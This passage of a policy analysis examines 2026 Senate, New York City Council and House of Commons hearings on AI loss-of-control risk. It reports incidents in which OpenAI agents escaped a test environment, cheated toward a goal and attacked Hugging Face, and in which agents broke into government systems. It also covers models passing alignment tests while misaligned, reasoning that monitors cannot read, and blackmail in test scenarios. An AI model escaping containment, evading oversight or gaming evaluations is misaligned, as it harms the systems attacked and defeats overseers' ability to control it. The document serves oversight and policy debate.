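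Whether liability is enough therefore depends on what one expects to go wrong. It is a sensible part of the answer to damaged hospitals and banks, which were Hawley's examples. His preference for liability fits his own view of the risk, since he said at the hearing that he was unsure AI would lead to human extinction. However, liability is a poor answer to the concerns of the researchers he had quoted in his letter. His support for federal testing suggests he also saw some need for prevention, but he spent most of the hearing on who should pay.

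He also ruled out the antitrust exemption that companies wanted in any national AI law. He said he would not let them write the rules or collude "any further". His suspicion is reasonable, because firms that coordinate on safety could also coordinate to shut out competitors. But if they can't agree to slow down, each has to keep pace with the others unless the government sets a limit for all of them, which is the kind of intervention Kokotajlo wanted.

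### China, and reasoning nobody can read

Kokotajlo's description of AI systems building their successors led senators to debate competition with China. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, said several times that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that America had to remain competitive. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, supported stronger safeguards but said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters of Michigan said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because slowing down could put America at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits.

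The discussion thus shifted from losing control to relative speed, much as it had in the House in 2025. Most of the witnesses' proposals did not require a pause. Incident reports and embedded evaluators need not delay development much. Kokotajlo's proposed limit on research computing would delay it substantially, but he argued that it would also slow China's progress. Peters and Ernst had a stronger objection to this proposal than to any other, but it was also the one that most needed detailed discussion of how Chinese companies depend on American advances.

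Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned the debate's underlying assumption about China. He said China has "severely restricted the internet and social media" and that he found it hard to believe its government would let rogue agents "go crazy" in such a controlled society. The witnesses at the 2025 House hearing had barely considered that China might restrain such agents.

Gallego's point makes an agreement with China more plausible but does not show that China would slow down on its own. China's leaders might fear rogue agents and still believe, wrongly, that they could contain them, as OpenAI did. Controlling what people publish, as Beijing's censors do, requires different skills from controlling an AI agent inside a laboratory.

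He then asked Hobbhahn how far AI was from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. The year before, researchers studying an OpenAI model had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand. Asked how anyone could monitor or regulate such systems, Hobbhahn said researchers had no reliable technical solution. They could train other models to interpret the reasoning, but he called that "a very brittle solution", and it would require trusting those models.

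This was the most useful technical exchange that reporters recorded. Gallego asked a precise question, got a direct answer, and stayed on the subject long enough to learn that the problem was unsolved. The exchange also bears on OpenAI's response to the attack, because monitoring a model's written reasoning works only while people or trustworthy software can read it. Hobbhahn's answer doesn't mean that monitoring has failed everywhere, since he described one model whose reasoning was partly unclear, and METR's investigators had just learned a great deal from what the agents wrote.

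### What went unasked and unanswered

In news accounts of the hearing, no senator asked Kokotajlo how he had arrived at 50% by the end of 2028, or whether the attack would have changed his estimate. The accounts also include no questions about how the government would measure the computing power that companies devote to research, which was the main practical problem with the hearing's most ambitious proposal.

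The accounts also include no follow-up to Kokotajlo's remark that the agents had done reasonably well on alignment tests. The remark deserved one because several proposals before Congress, including Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, rely on tests to identify dangerous models. A senator could have asked which tests the agents had passed and what would have caught the problem. Senators also seem to have asked nothing further about Painter's comment that the attack was a by-product of a more ambitious goal. Pursuing it would have moved the discussion from the damage to Hugging Face to the reasons the agents cheated.

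Altman could have answered some of these questions, but Hawley said Altman had declined his invitation. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday, five days before the hearing, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but it does not explain why nobody else from OpenAI appeared. Reports do not say whether Hawley would have accepted a substitute.

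Nobody from OpenAI, which ran the test, gave sworn evidence about why testing continued after May, what the redacted passages of its report contained, or how many other groups of agents had escaped. Painter could describe METR's findings but not what OpenAI had withheld, and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two years before the attack. Private meetings may have informed lawmakers, but they create no public record that other experts can check.

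Hawley held the hearing a day before his own deadline for OpenAI's answers and documents, so senators could not count on having them when they questioned the witnesses. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a Brennan Center for Justice brief published on the eve of the hearing, Toh (2026) urged the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. To do that, Congress would need evidence that OpenAI had not selected. A Senate committee can subpoena a reluctant witness, but Hawley had relied on an invitation. The experts quoted by Common Dreams wanted a permanent federal body that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents, because no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate this one.

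## The New York City Council hearing, October 2026

On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council, which usually deals with matters such as housing and the police budget, held a hearing on the dangers of AI, including human extinction. Council members questioned an OpenAI manager under oath, five days after the Senate hearing that the company did not attend. *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, from the civic technology group BetaNYC, lists 106 speakers over about ten hours.

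### Why a city council took up the subject

Council speaker Julie Menin called the hearing after AI agents had broken into the systems of several organisations, including federal agencies, according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). Menin, who once ran the city's consumer protection department, treated AI as an unregulated product. She said in an interview for *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) that the city already regulated "everything from barber shops to nail salons".

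The council can pass local laws on safety and business as long as they do not conflict with state or federal law. It can also investigate matters within its powers and take sworn testimony. It has no special role in preventing extinction, but it can set conditions on what companies sell or use in the city. It had already done so for AI with Local Law 144 of 2021, which regulates automated hiring tools to combat discrimination. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the country.

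*‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that all 51 council members sat together as a Committee of the Whole for the first time since 2022. Menin had invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but none of them came. Meta agreed to send someone else, and Menin said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to do so only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Ya Libnan.

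The week before the New York City Council's hearing, the Senate held one on many of the same issues, with one of the same witnesses. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* repeats the city's claim that it was the first in the nation, and the world, to hold such a hearing. The Council made a better claim in its own announcement, which said the hearing would include the companies' first public testimony under oath since the recent incidents.

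### What Coxon and Turner said

Three former employees of AI companies testified. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, came voluntarily and in person. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo testified remotely under subpoena. A subpoena can help a willing witness by giving him some protection if his former company complains that he broke a confidentiality agreement. Kokotajlo repeated his Senate warning that companies are getting worse at spotting misaligned AI.

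Coxon said that "on the current path" he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs". He added, without giving a probability, that this "could end in human extinction". He blamed a start-up culture of moving fast and fixing things later, and said that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully.

Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Much of his other reported testimony concerned how Google makes decisions. He said he had tried to stop its deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. He said Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing what he had sent. This account is easier to check than his probability estimate because the documents should exist.

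Menin asked how to balance the development of frontier models against the race with China. Turner replied that China was not America's only potential adversary, and that there was a "reasonably high chance" that American companies were building another. He used the question to return to loss of control, whereas in Washington questions about China had usually moved the discussion away from it.

### What the probabilities rest on

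Turner's figure is a personal probability, which expresses how strongly he believes something after weighing the evidence and arguments he knows. An insurer who gives a house a 1% chance of burning down this year can point to thousands of similar houses, but there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate how often people lose control of them. Personal probabilities are legitimate, and people use them whenever they bet on an election, but they depend heavily on the judgment of the person who gives them.

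Such a figure can be reached by breaking the event into steps and multiplying their probabilities. The numbers below are invented and don't come from any witness.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones have happened | Worried observer | Sceptical observer |
|---|---|---|
| Companies build AI that is able to overpower people | 80% | 50% |
| That AI is seriously misaligned | 60% | 25% |
| People fail to stop it | 70% | 25% |
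| Chance of a takeover | 34% | 3% |

The two observers differ by less than a factor of three on every step, but their conclusions differ by a factor of about 11. The method is also biased toward low answers, because adding more steps tends to push the answer down and leaving out other routes to the same disaster makes it too low. Many people skip the arithmetic and give a number that matches their general impression, which is not necessarily worse.

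Forecasters earn some trust if, over many predictions, the things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Forecasts of rain can be checked this way, but a forecast of an event that can happen only once cannot, because a one-in-three chance is compatible with either outcome. Success on short-term questions about AI is at best indirect evidence that a forecaster can predict such an event, and even leading forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

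Council members can still learn from Coxon and Turner. A phrase such as "serious risk" could mean 2% or 60%, and a number removes that ambiguity. Members also learn that people who have worked inside these companies, and have seen evidence that outsiders have not, do not regard catastrophe as remote. Even a member who thinks Turner's estimate is ten times too high would still put the risk at about 3%, far more than cities tolerate from bridges or gas mains.

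The three witnesses' warnings were not independent, because the former employees moved in overlapping circles and knew many of the same arguments. Menin had invited them because they had raised the alarm, and people who left the same companies without worrying about extinction had less reason to appear. The two figures can't be averaged or ranked as reported, because "loses control" and "takeover" may not mean the same thing and neither figure came with a date.

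A high probability also doesn't show that a particular law would help. That depends on how far the law would reduce the danger, which neither man's headline figure measures. Yoshua Bengio came closer in 2023, when he gave senators an estimate of how far good regulation could cut the risk, though that was also a personal estimate. Coxon's phrase "on the current path" gave members an obvious chance to ask what his estimate would be on a different path, for example if the council passed its bills.

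### The companies decline to give a number

OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations. Google sent Alice Friend and Meta sent Shane Cahill, who also work on policy. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, was probably the best placed of the four to discuss technical evidence.

Menin asked each of them to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", which could mean how likely that scenario is or how bad it would be. Dwyer took the question to be about likelihood. "I don't know," she said, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), adding that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best". None of the other companies gave a figure either, and Menin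 called their answers "troubling at best".

Dwyer's "I don't know" was defensible. OpenAI has no more of a track record with superintelligence than Turner does, and a precise figure from a company might have sounded like a measurement. Her claim that the number doesn't matter is weaker. Every level she mentioned is high enough to justify doing something, but the number affects how much to do. If a cyberattack would cost $1 trillion, removing a 20% chance of it is worth about $200 billion, and removing a 1% chance about $10 billion. A safety rule that cost $50 billion would make sense only in the first case.

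Anthropic had less excuse than OpenAI for offering no figures, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and three of its researchers had already given their own publicly. A representative could have reported these as personal views rather than company findings.

A company witness also has a legal reason to avoid giving figures. Under the recklessness standard Josh Hawley had proposed in the Senate, sworn testimony that the risk was 10% would help a plaintiff prove the company knew about it. This may not have been anyone's motive in New York, but harsher liability could make companies less candid at hearings.

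The most important part of Dwyer's answer was her statement that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that they can keep the models under human control. That is a demanding standard, and OpenAI's agents had spent part of the summer outside its control. Dwyer's standard contained no number, but other dangerous industries have to make such a case in figures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, uses a benchmark of about one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core will suffer serious damage, and engineers estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. If AI companies can't yet produce a comparable estimate, it is fair for them to say so, but by Dwyer's standard the lack of an estimate is also a reason not to train the next model.

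The companies could have answered narrower questions with numbers they already have, such as how many times their agents have left a test environment without permission, how often monitoring missed it, and what share of their computing power goes to safety. These figures would not give the probability of extinction, but outsiders could check them and track them over time.

Menin also asked who is liable when a model causes death or serious financial harm, and was visibly frustrated by the lack of direct answers. Friend said that "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI". That principle covers a criminal who uses a chatbot, but not the case Paul Ohm had raised with senators, a break-in that no person intended.

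Jumaane Williams, the city's elected public advocate, asked the companies which safeguard they would resist most, and why. His office's press release, *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS* (2026), explains that lawmakers should then aim for that safeguard. The question was a good way to find out which rules would cost companies most, although a company may also fight a rule because it is expensive and useless. Williams also raised instrumental convergence, citing a conversation with Anthropic's chatbot Claude about how far AI might go to preserve itself. A chatbot can explain that idea because people have written about it, so the conversation is little evidence of what Claude would do.

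Not everyone wanted the council to concentrate on such dangers. A lawyer from EPIC, a privacy organisation, urged members to address the harms that AI was already causing New Yorkers.

### SpaceXAI and the subpoena

SpaceXAI was the only invited company that did not appear. The council had issued a subpoena requiring Musk or another representative to testify. Menin had never used this power before, according to *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI* (Tissera, 2026). The company replied to the subpoena but sent nobody. Menin called this a "direct violation" and said the council would go to court.

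The company gave way 11 days later, on 16 October, when Gabriela Castillo Madrid, its senior manager of global government affairs, testified. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* quotes Menin crediting the subpoena and the threat of further legal action. New York therefore got further than Hawley, who had only invited Sam Altman, or the British committee that Mark Zuckerberg turned down.

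However, it got little information. Devin Kim, a former employee, said that SpaceXAI had fired him after he raised safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok, and that only three of its 200 technical staff had worked on safety training. Castillo Madrid said she was unaware of his dismissal or his allegations. The subpoena let the company choose its representative, so the company could send someone who did not know the answers. A subpoena for a named safety manager or for staffing records would have made this harder.

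The second hearing was also about a different kind of harm. Menin showed that Grok could produce a sexualised image of her within seconds, and Jess Asato, a British MP, described her legal dispute with the company behind Grok over explicit images of herself. These are serious abuses that, unlike loss of control, a legislator can demonstrate in a committee room.

### What the ten bills would do

The council considered ten bills on 5 October. The table draws on news reports and on the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, in Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*.

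| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| 2602 | Require an outside body to validate AI systems before companies market, sell or deploy them |
| 2599 and 2603 | Set rules for chatbots and require companies to disclose information about AI |
| 2600 | Let people sue AI companies, including when someone has bypassed a tool's safeguards |
| 2601 | Require companies to report AI incidents |
| 2605 | Give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay |
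| 504 | Ban unauthorised AI-generated depictions of elected officials |
| 2604, 2606 and 161 | Probably include emergency planning and protection for workers who report dangers, both of which the Chamber supports |

The package would also require AI systems sold in the city to have a kill switch.

Bill 2602 resembles the licensing that Altman requested in 2023, but he wanted it only for the most advanced models, and the bill does not clearly separate these from ordinary business software. It would therefore regulate most companies more strictly than Altman proposed. It may also regulate the developers of the most advanced models less strictly, because a validator able to check a customer-service tool may be unable to tell whether a frontier model is behaving deceptively.

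The whistleblower reward is the most original proposal. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* describes it as the first of its kind in the country, though federal securities regulators already pay for tips in a similar way. The reward would give insiders a financial reason to speak, which California's law does not. But the money would come from fines, so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law would receive nothing.

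### How far a city's powers reach

Loss of control could begin on a company's own computers, in another state, before anyone in New York can buy the product. A rule triggered by sale or deployment in the city would not have covered the internal OpenAI model behind the attack on Hugging Face. A kill switch would help with a system still running where its maker can reach it, but would do little about an agent that had copied itself elsewhere.

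The city can still influence what happens outside it. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the farms were in other states. By the same logic, New York might ban the sale of models whose developers skip certain tests during training, which would give it leverage over companies that want customers in the city. The ban would not constrain a developer that sells nothing there or keeps its most dangerous model to itself.

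The employment bills may reach further, because OpenAI and Google have offices in the city and an engineer there may know about a training run in California. Emergency planning is most clearly within the council's powers, since the city runs public hospitals and a water system that agents or criminals could attack. Such planning would limit the damage from the kind of attack Kurt Gaudette described to senators, but it would not help much with the outcome Coxon fears most.

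### Whether to leave it to Washington

The Chamber argued that a separate city regime would fragment the rules, burden small businesses and require companies to meet standards that did not yet exist. From within New York's technology industry, AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026) similarly argued that a city permit system for every AI tool would harm start-ups most. Google's representative asked for a comprehensive federal framework.

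Menin answered that cities should lead when the federal government is "deregulating or failing to act", a subject on which she had taught a course at Columbia University. Days before the hearing, President Trump had signed a voluntary agreement with the companies, and Menin told members that the idea of AI regulating itself "defies all reason". She also argued that regulation would make people trust AI more, so the city could remain a centre of the industry.

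She is right that the lack of a federal law is no reason for a city to do nothing. Her comparison with barber shops is less convincing. Other cities' rules don't affect a barber who works in one city, but a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If 50 cities each required their own validation, costs would rise much faster than safety would improve.

The Chamber's argument about state law is stronger than its argument about federal law. New York State's RAISE Act requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Requiring them to report incidents to the city as well would add little unless the council defined incidents more broadly than the state does. Emergency plans and rewards for whistleblowers would overlap much less with the state law.

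A city law might also not survive a federal challenge. Gioino recounts that Trump created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and that Colorado gutted its own law five weeks after becoming the first target. A broad bill such as 2602 would be an easier target than a narrow one about whistleblowers.

On 20 October, BKReader reported that the council was still considering the whistleblower reward and the ban on depictions of officials, and that its technology committee planned more correspondence and legislative proposals. The Chamber published its objections six days later. A bill needs a majority of the council before it goes to the mayor, and 34 of the 51 members can override a veto.

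## The House of Commons inquiry into AI safety, autumn 2026

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in October 2026, eight days after New York's council did. The select committee has 11 MPs, seven of them Labour, and its chair is Liam Byrne, a former Labour minister. It heard from researchers, companies and officials on a single afternoon and agreed a report four weeks later. The human rights committee had taken 14 months from launching its inquiry to publishing its report.

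The Business and Trade Committee came to AI safety through an inquiry into AI and work. Its *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records three ministers giving evidence on 8 July, at the end of that inquiry. Two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By September, the committee also covered innovation and science, which the government had moved into the business department.

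Another committee, Science, Innovation and Technology, asked about the attack first. On 4 September its chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what companies had to report after such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also asked why Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could go on chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, after taking a lobbying job at Anthropic.

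### The questions of 22 September

Byrne's committee published its letters to the four companies on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026) called the letters a summons, but they only invited the companies to attend. All four sent someone, including Meta, whose founder Mark Zuckerberg had turned down an earlier Commons inquiry.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) gave examples of questions members might ask. One was whether companies should decide if a model is powerful enough to need independent safety testing, or whether the law should require testing before release. This question is about rules, so it fits none of the six types, but it points to a real weakness in voluntary testing, because a company that decides which of its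 models are dangerous can avoid a test without refusing one.

The committee also asked whether companies would accept a legal duty to report serious incidents. Its examples were models that deceive people, get around safeguards or copy themselves without permission, and signs that people may be losing control. Whoever drafted this list understood the technical warnings. All of these incidents can happen without anyone getting hurt, whereas California's SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

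The last example was the question of what prevents "a race to the bottom in safety" between companies or countries. In Washington, members had usually mentioned China as a reason not to slow down. The MPs treated the race as a source of danger and asked which international requirements should be mandatory.

None of the examples concerned jobs, legal liability or the probability of a catastrophe. Like the Californian legislators in 2024, the committee largely took the danger as given and asked what to do about it. This left more time to discuss remedies, but it also meant the committee did not ask the companies the question about probability that they had declined to answer in New York.

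### The researchers

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists 11 witnesses for 13 October, in three panels that started an hour apart. A witness on a panel of four had about 15 minutes, including members' questions.

Daniel Kokotajlo was addressing his third legislature in two weeks. He had explained to the US Senate how automated AI research could leave people unable to notice misalignment. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, now works on AI standards. Aengus Lynch was lead author on a 2025 study, published by Anthropic, in which models from several companies resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios. Geoffrey Irving had been chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, whose director was due to appear two hours later. Koopman (2026) had reported in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*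 that Parliament also invited Jacob Coxon, but he is not on the list for that day.

Kokotajlo told MPs that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high" (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). This is a claim about the companies' willingness to take risks, not about how large the risks are. It seems to conflict with what OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer had told New York the week before, that a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. Both statements could be true if OpenAI thinks the chance is far below 1%, or if it doesn't follow its stated standard. A committee can investigate which is the case by asking OpenAI what result would make it stop training a model, and whether any result ever has.

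A former OpenAI researcher also told the committee about an Anthropic employee who had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. This second-hand account of one person's view is weak evidence about the real probability, but it suggests that some people at these companies have considered odds well above the level Dwyer called unacceptable.

The evidence about OpenAI's culture was easier to check. Kokotajlo said he had felt pressure "to mince my words a bit" in public, and that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Adler described resistance to calling the technology "dangerous" and said that whether it is "does not depend on whether you call it dangerous". If managers blocked a forecast, a draft should exist, and probably some correspondence, which the committee could request.

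Both men left OpenAI in 2024, and Adler acknowledged that its culture may have changed since. Their accounts are therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI behaves now and of little use for judging the other three companies. They are better evidence that a company can keep legislators from learning what its own staff believe about the risks.

### The companies' turn

The committee put the researchers' evidence to the companies straight away. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, a member of the House of Lords who had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak's government founded the institute. OpenAI sent Tom Duff Gordon, Google DeepMind sent Owen Larter and Meta sent Rob Sherman.

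Kokotajlo and others had described OpenAI's conduct to the Senate two weeks earlier, with nobody from the company there to reply. Companies often answer such evidence weeks later, in a written submission that few people read. Byrne scheduled former employees and companies on the same day, as New York had done. This gave the companies almost no time to draft a reply, and members could ask about specific allegations while they remembered the witness's wording.

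Another advantage of questioning the four companies together was that it revealed their lack of a common position on what the law should require. In separate submissions, each could have expressed general support for sensible regulation. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe".

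Byrne chose that word while launching an inquiry, which gave him a reason to make the session sound dramatic. But the companies had disagreed elsewhere. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack, while Google's representative in New York asked for a single federal framework. The disagreement weakens the case for waiting until the industry agrees on standards, as Sam Altman recommended to the US Senate in 2025. It also gives ministers a choice of allies if they decide to legislate on testing or incident reporting.

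All four representatives worked on policy. They could commit their companies to a position on mandatory testing, but an engineer would have been better able to explain why monitoring had failed or how an evaluation worked. Anthropic had sent a technical witness to New York. The committee invited the companies and let them choose their witnesses, as New York had done when it subpoenaed SpaceXAI.

### The officials, and what voluntary access leaves out

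The third panel consisted of Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute; Cat Little, the senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office; and Alexandra Jones from the business department. According to Byrne, senior officials admitted that the government had still not decided how or when it would act, more than two years after saying it would seek legislation.

In the meantime, Britain has relied on the institute's voluntary arrangements with the companies. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, called the institute an internationally recognised centre of expertise but pointed out that it is not a regulator. The report said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about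 whether a model is safe.

The last of these weaknesses is the most serious. If the institute tests a model and concludes that it could help someone attack a power grid, but the company's own testers conclude that its safeguards are good enough, the company can still release it. The institute could publish its findings, but it would risk losing access to the next model.

A legal requirement could also make companies less open than they are under voluntary access. A company may show more to researchers who cannot punish it than to a regulator, because its lawyers will want to limit contact with the regulator. The committee seems to have recognised this, since it credited cooperation with enabling the institute's work and wanted to protect that cooperation. Giving the institute a legal right to examine models while another body enforces the rules would preserve some of this openness, but companies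 would still know that a bad finding could reach the regulator.

### Ten gaps and five approaches

The committee organised its report around ten gaps in British law. Other legislatures had already argued over most of them.

| Gap | Where it had come up before |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties or $500 million of damage |
| No legal power to get access to models | Lord Tarassenko suggested one in the Lords in January |
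| No independent verification of safety claims | California required outside audits in SB 1047 and dropped them from SB 53 |
| Too little control over internal use, training and containment | The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was for OpenAI's internal use |
| No safety evidence required before release | Altman proposed tests and licences in 2023 |
| No mandatory incident reporting | SB 53 requires reports but did not cover the Hugging Face attack |
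| No power to restrict or halt deployment | SB 1047 would have barred the release of unreasonably risky models |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Californians disputed who is responsible for altered copies of open models |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Josh Hawley made this his main subject in the US Senate |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | New York's council considered paying them rewards |

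The gap on internal use matters most for loss of control. Most earlier proposals, including several in New York, would have applied when a company sold or released a model. The committee instead wanted controls on training and what it called "enforceable containment". Under such rules, OpenAI's failure to keep its agents inside a test could have been an offence or a regulatory breach, whatever the agents did next.

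Defining acceptable harm may be the hardest task. In *AI safety*, a Commons Library briefing published the day before the hearing, Rough (2026) notes that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Legislators can set a threshold for deaths or financial damage, as California did. Setting an acceptable probability of losing control of AI is much harder because nobody can reliably measure that probability.

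The committee thought that no single remedy would be enough and set out five approaches:

- specific laws and regulations for known risks
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with protections and remedies for individuals
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

These approaches deal with different dangers. Criminal penalties could deter a person who uses a model to plan an attack, but not an AI agent that attacks without being told to. Digital rights mostly help people after something has gone wrong. The duty to prevent harm, which resembles the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047, is the broadest because it would apply to dangers that Parliament had not foreseen. Its weakness is that companies would not know exactly what it required until a regulator or a court told them.

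The committee mainly asked the government for a strategy that explains how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. It also wanted the state to recruit and keep people who understand frontier AI, and said regulation had to become more flexible. The report is the first of a series, and the committee published it with a call for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20.

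### From question to text

Incident reporting came up at every stage of the inquiry. In September the committee asked whether companies accepted a legal requirement to report incidents. In October Kokotajlo described research that OpenAI had not let him and his colleagues publish, which gave a reason to want such a requirement. In November the committee included the lack of mandatory reporting among the ten gaps it identified.

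The September question listed deception, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised replication and failing human control, but the report's summary refers only to "mandatory incident reporting". The definition of an incident is the most important part of such a law, as California discovered after the Hugging Face attack. If ministers adopt the phrase without the September list, they could pass a law with the same gap.

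The power to stop deployment arose less directly, since none of the published questions mentioned it. But mandatory testing raises the issue, because a test gives little protection if a company can fail it and release the model anyway. Kokotajlo's evidence also pointed towards such a power, since people who think the industry tolerates too much risk will not want the industry to have the final decision. The MPs wrote in their report that decisions about acceptable risk must "ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

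A minister would need several of the other missing powers before using the power to order a company to stop. If acceptable risk were undefined, the company could challenge the order as arbitrary. Without access to models and incident reports, the minister might not learn of the danger until after release.

The power would also have limited reach. Britain could keep a model off its own market, which would matter to companies that want British customers, but it could not stop OpenAI from training or using the same model in California. The committee pointed out that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it is based in London, though its American parent company can train models elsewhere.

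### What moved into the background

The researchers' influence on the report is clearest in its statement that frontier AI is advancing faster than people can manage its risks. The committee cites oral evidence for this, all of it from the first 23 questions and so probably from the opening panel. It also records that agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, which earlier committees could describe only as possibilities.

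The summary says much less about where the danger might lead. It does not mention superintelligence, extinction or automated AI research, although Kokotajlo's case to legislators depends on all three. The opening chapter lists loss of control between misuse and cyberattacks. The human rights committee had made a similar choice in its September summary.

The report's opening chapter gives more prominence to misuse, relying on MI5. On 13 October, the day of the hearing, the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. The committee cited his warning that "rogue actors" were interested in using AI for reconnaissance, methods of attack and biological weapons. Smith (2026), in *AI giants face UK parliament over safety and regulation*, reported the warning together with the companies' testimony. McCallum's earlier warning, which Lord Fairfax had quoted in the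 Lords, was about systems that act without a human.

Misuse is an easier subject for a parliamentary report because it involves an identifiable enemy, the security services already work on it, and nobody has to settle whether a model could have goals of its own. It is also a serious danger. The committee added that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, which makes misuse harder to prevent.

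The softer language did less damage than Richard Blumenthal's question about jobs did in 2023, because the committee's remedies still fit the original warning. Controls on internal training and containment would apply to a company that automates its research, whether or not the summary uses that term. But a minister who reads only the summary might think these controls are meant to prevent leaks and hacking, and accept a weaker version that does not cover automated research.

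### Safety as a condition of growth

The committee's title, *Guardrails for growth*, reflects the MPs' view that safety rules support growth, an argument the researchers had little reason to make. The MPs reasoned that Britain must spread AI through its economy to benefit from it. They argued that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. Julie Menin had argued much the same in New York, while Ted Cruz had argued the opposite in the US Senate.

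Estimates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development suggest that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over a decade. The committee's report translates this into up to £38 billion of extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

Both amounts come from the top of the range. At the bottom, the same calculation gives roughly £12 billion a year and £120 billion after a decade. Estimates like these depend heavily on how quickly firms adopt AI, so trust could plausibly account for part of the difference. But the estimates do not measure how regulation would affect trust or how trust would affect adoption.

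The link between trust and adoption is also weaker than the committee suggests. ChatGPT attracted hundreds of millions of users even though its makers had warned for years that the technology could be dangerous. Hospitals, banks and government departments are probably more cautious because they are accountable for what their systems do, so the committee's argument is stronger for them than for the public.

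A law designed to increase trust could also differ from one designed to increase safety. Mandatory reporting might reduce public trust at first, because people would hear about more incidents. A company could protect trust by hiding its failures, as long as nobody found out. The committee avoided this problem by asking for independent verification, so that trust would depend on evidence.

The argument gave MPs who cared mainly about the economy a reason to support rules on containment and testing, and it implied that Britain could earn money by exporting AI assurance (checking that AI systems are safe). But it also tied the case for safety to economic forecasts. If AI spread quickly through the economy despite further accidents, a minister could conclude that the rules were unnecessary.

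### Burnham draws a line

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, declined in September to back a ban on superintelligence that more than 70 MPs and peers supported. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, made up mainly of select committee chairs, that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". According to Self's *Burnham* (2026), the prime minister meant the prospect of AI systems that build their successors without human control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives his central principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

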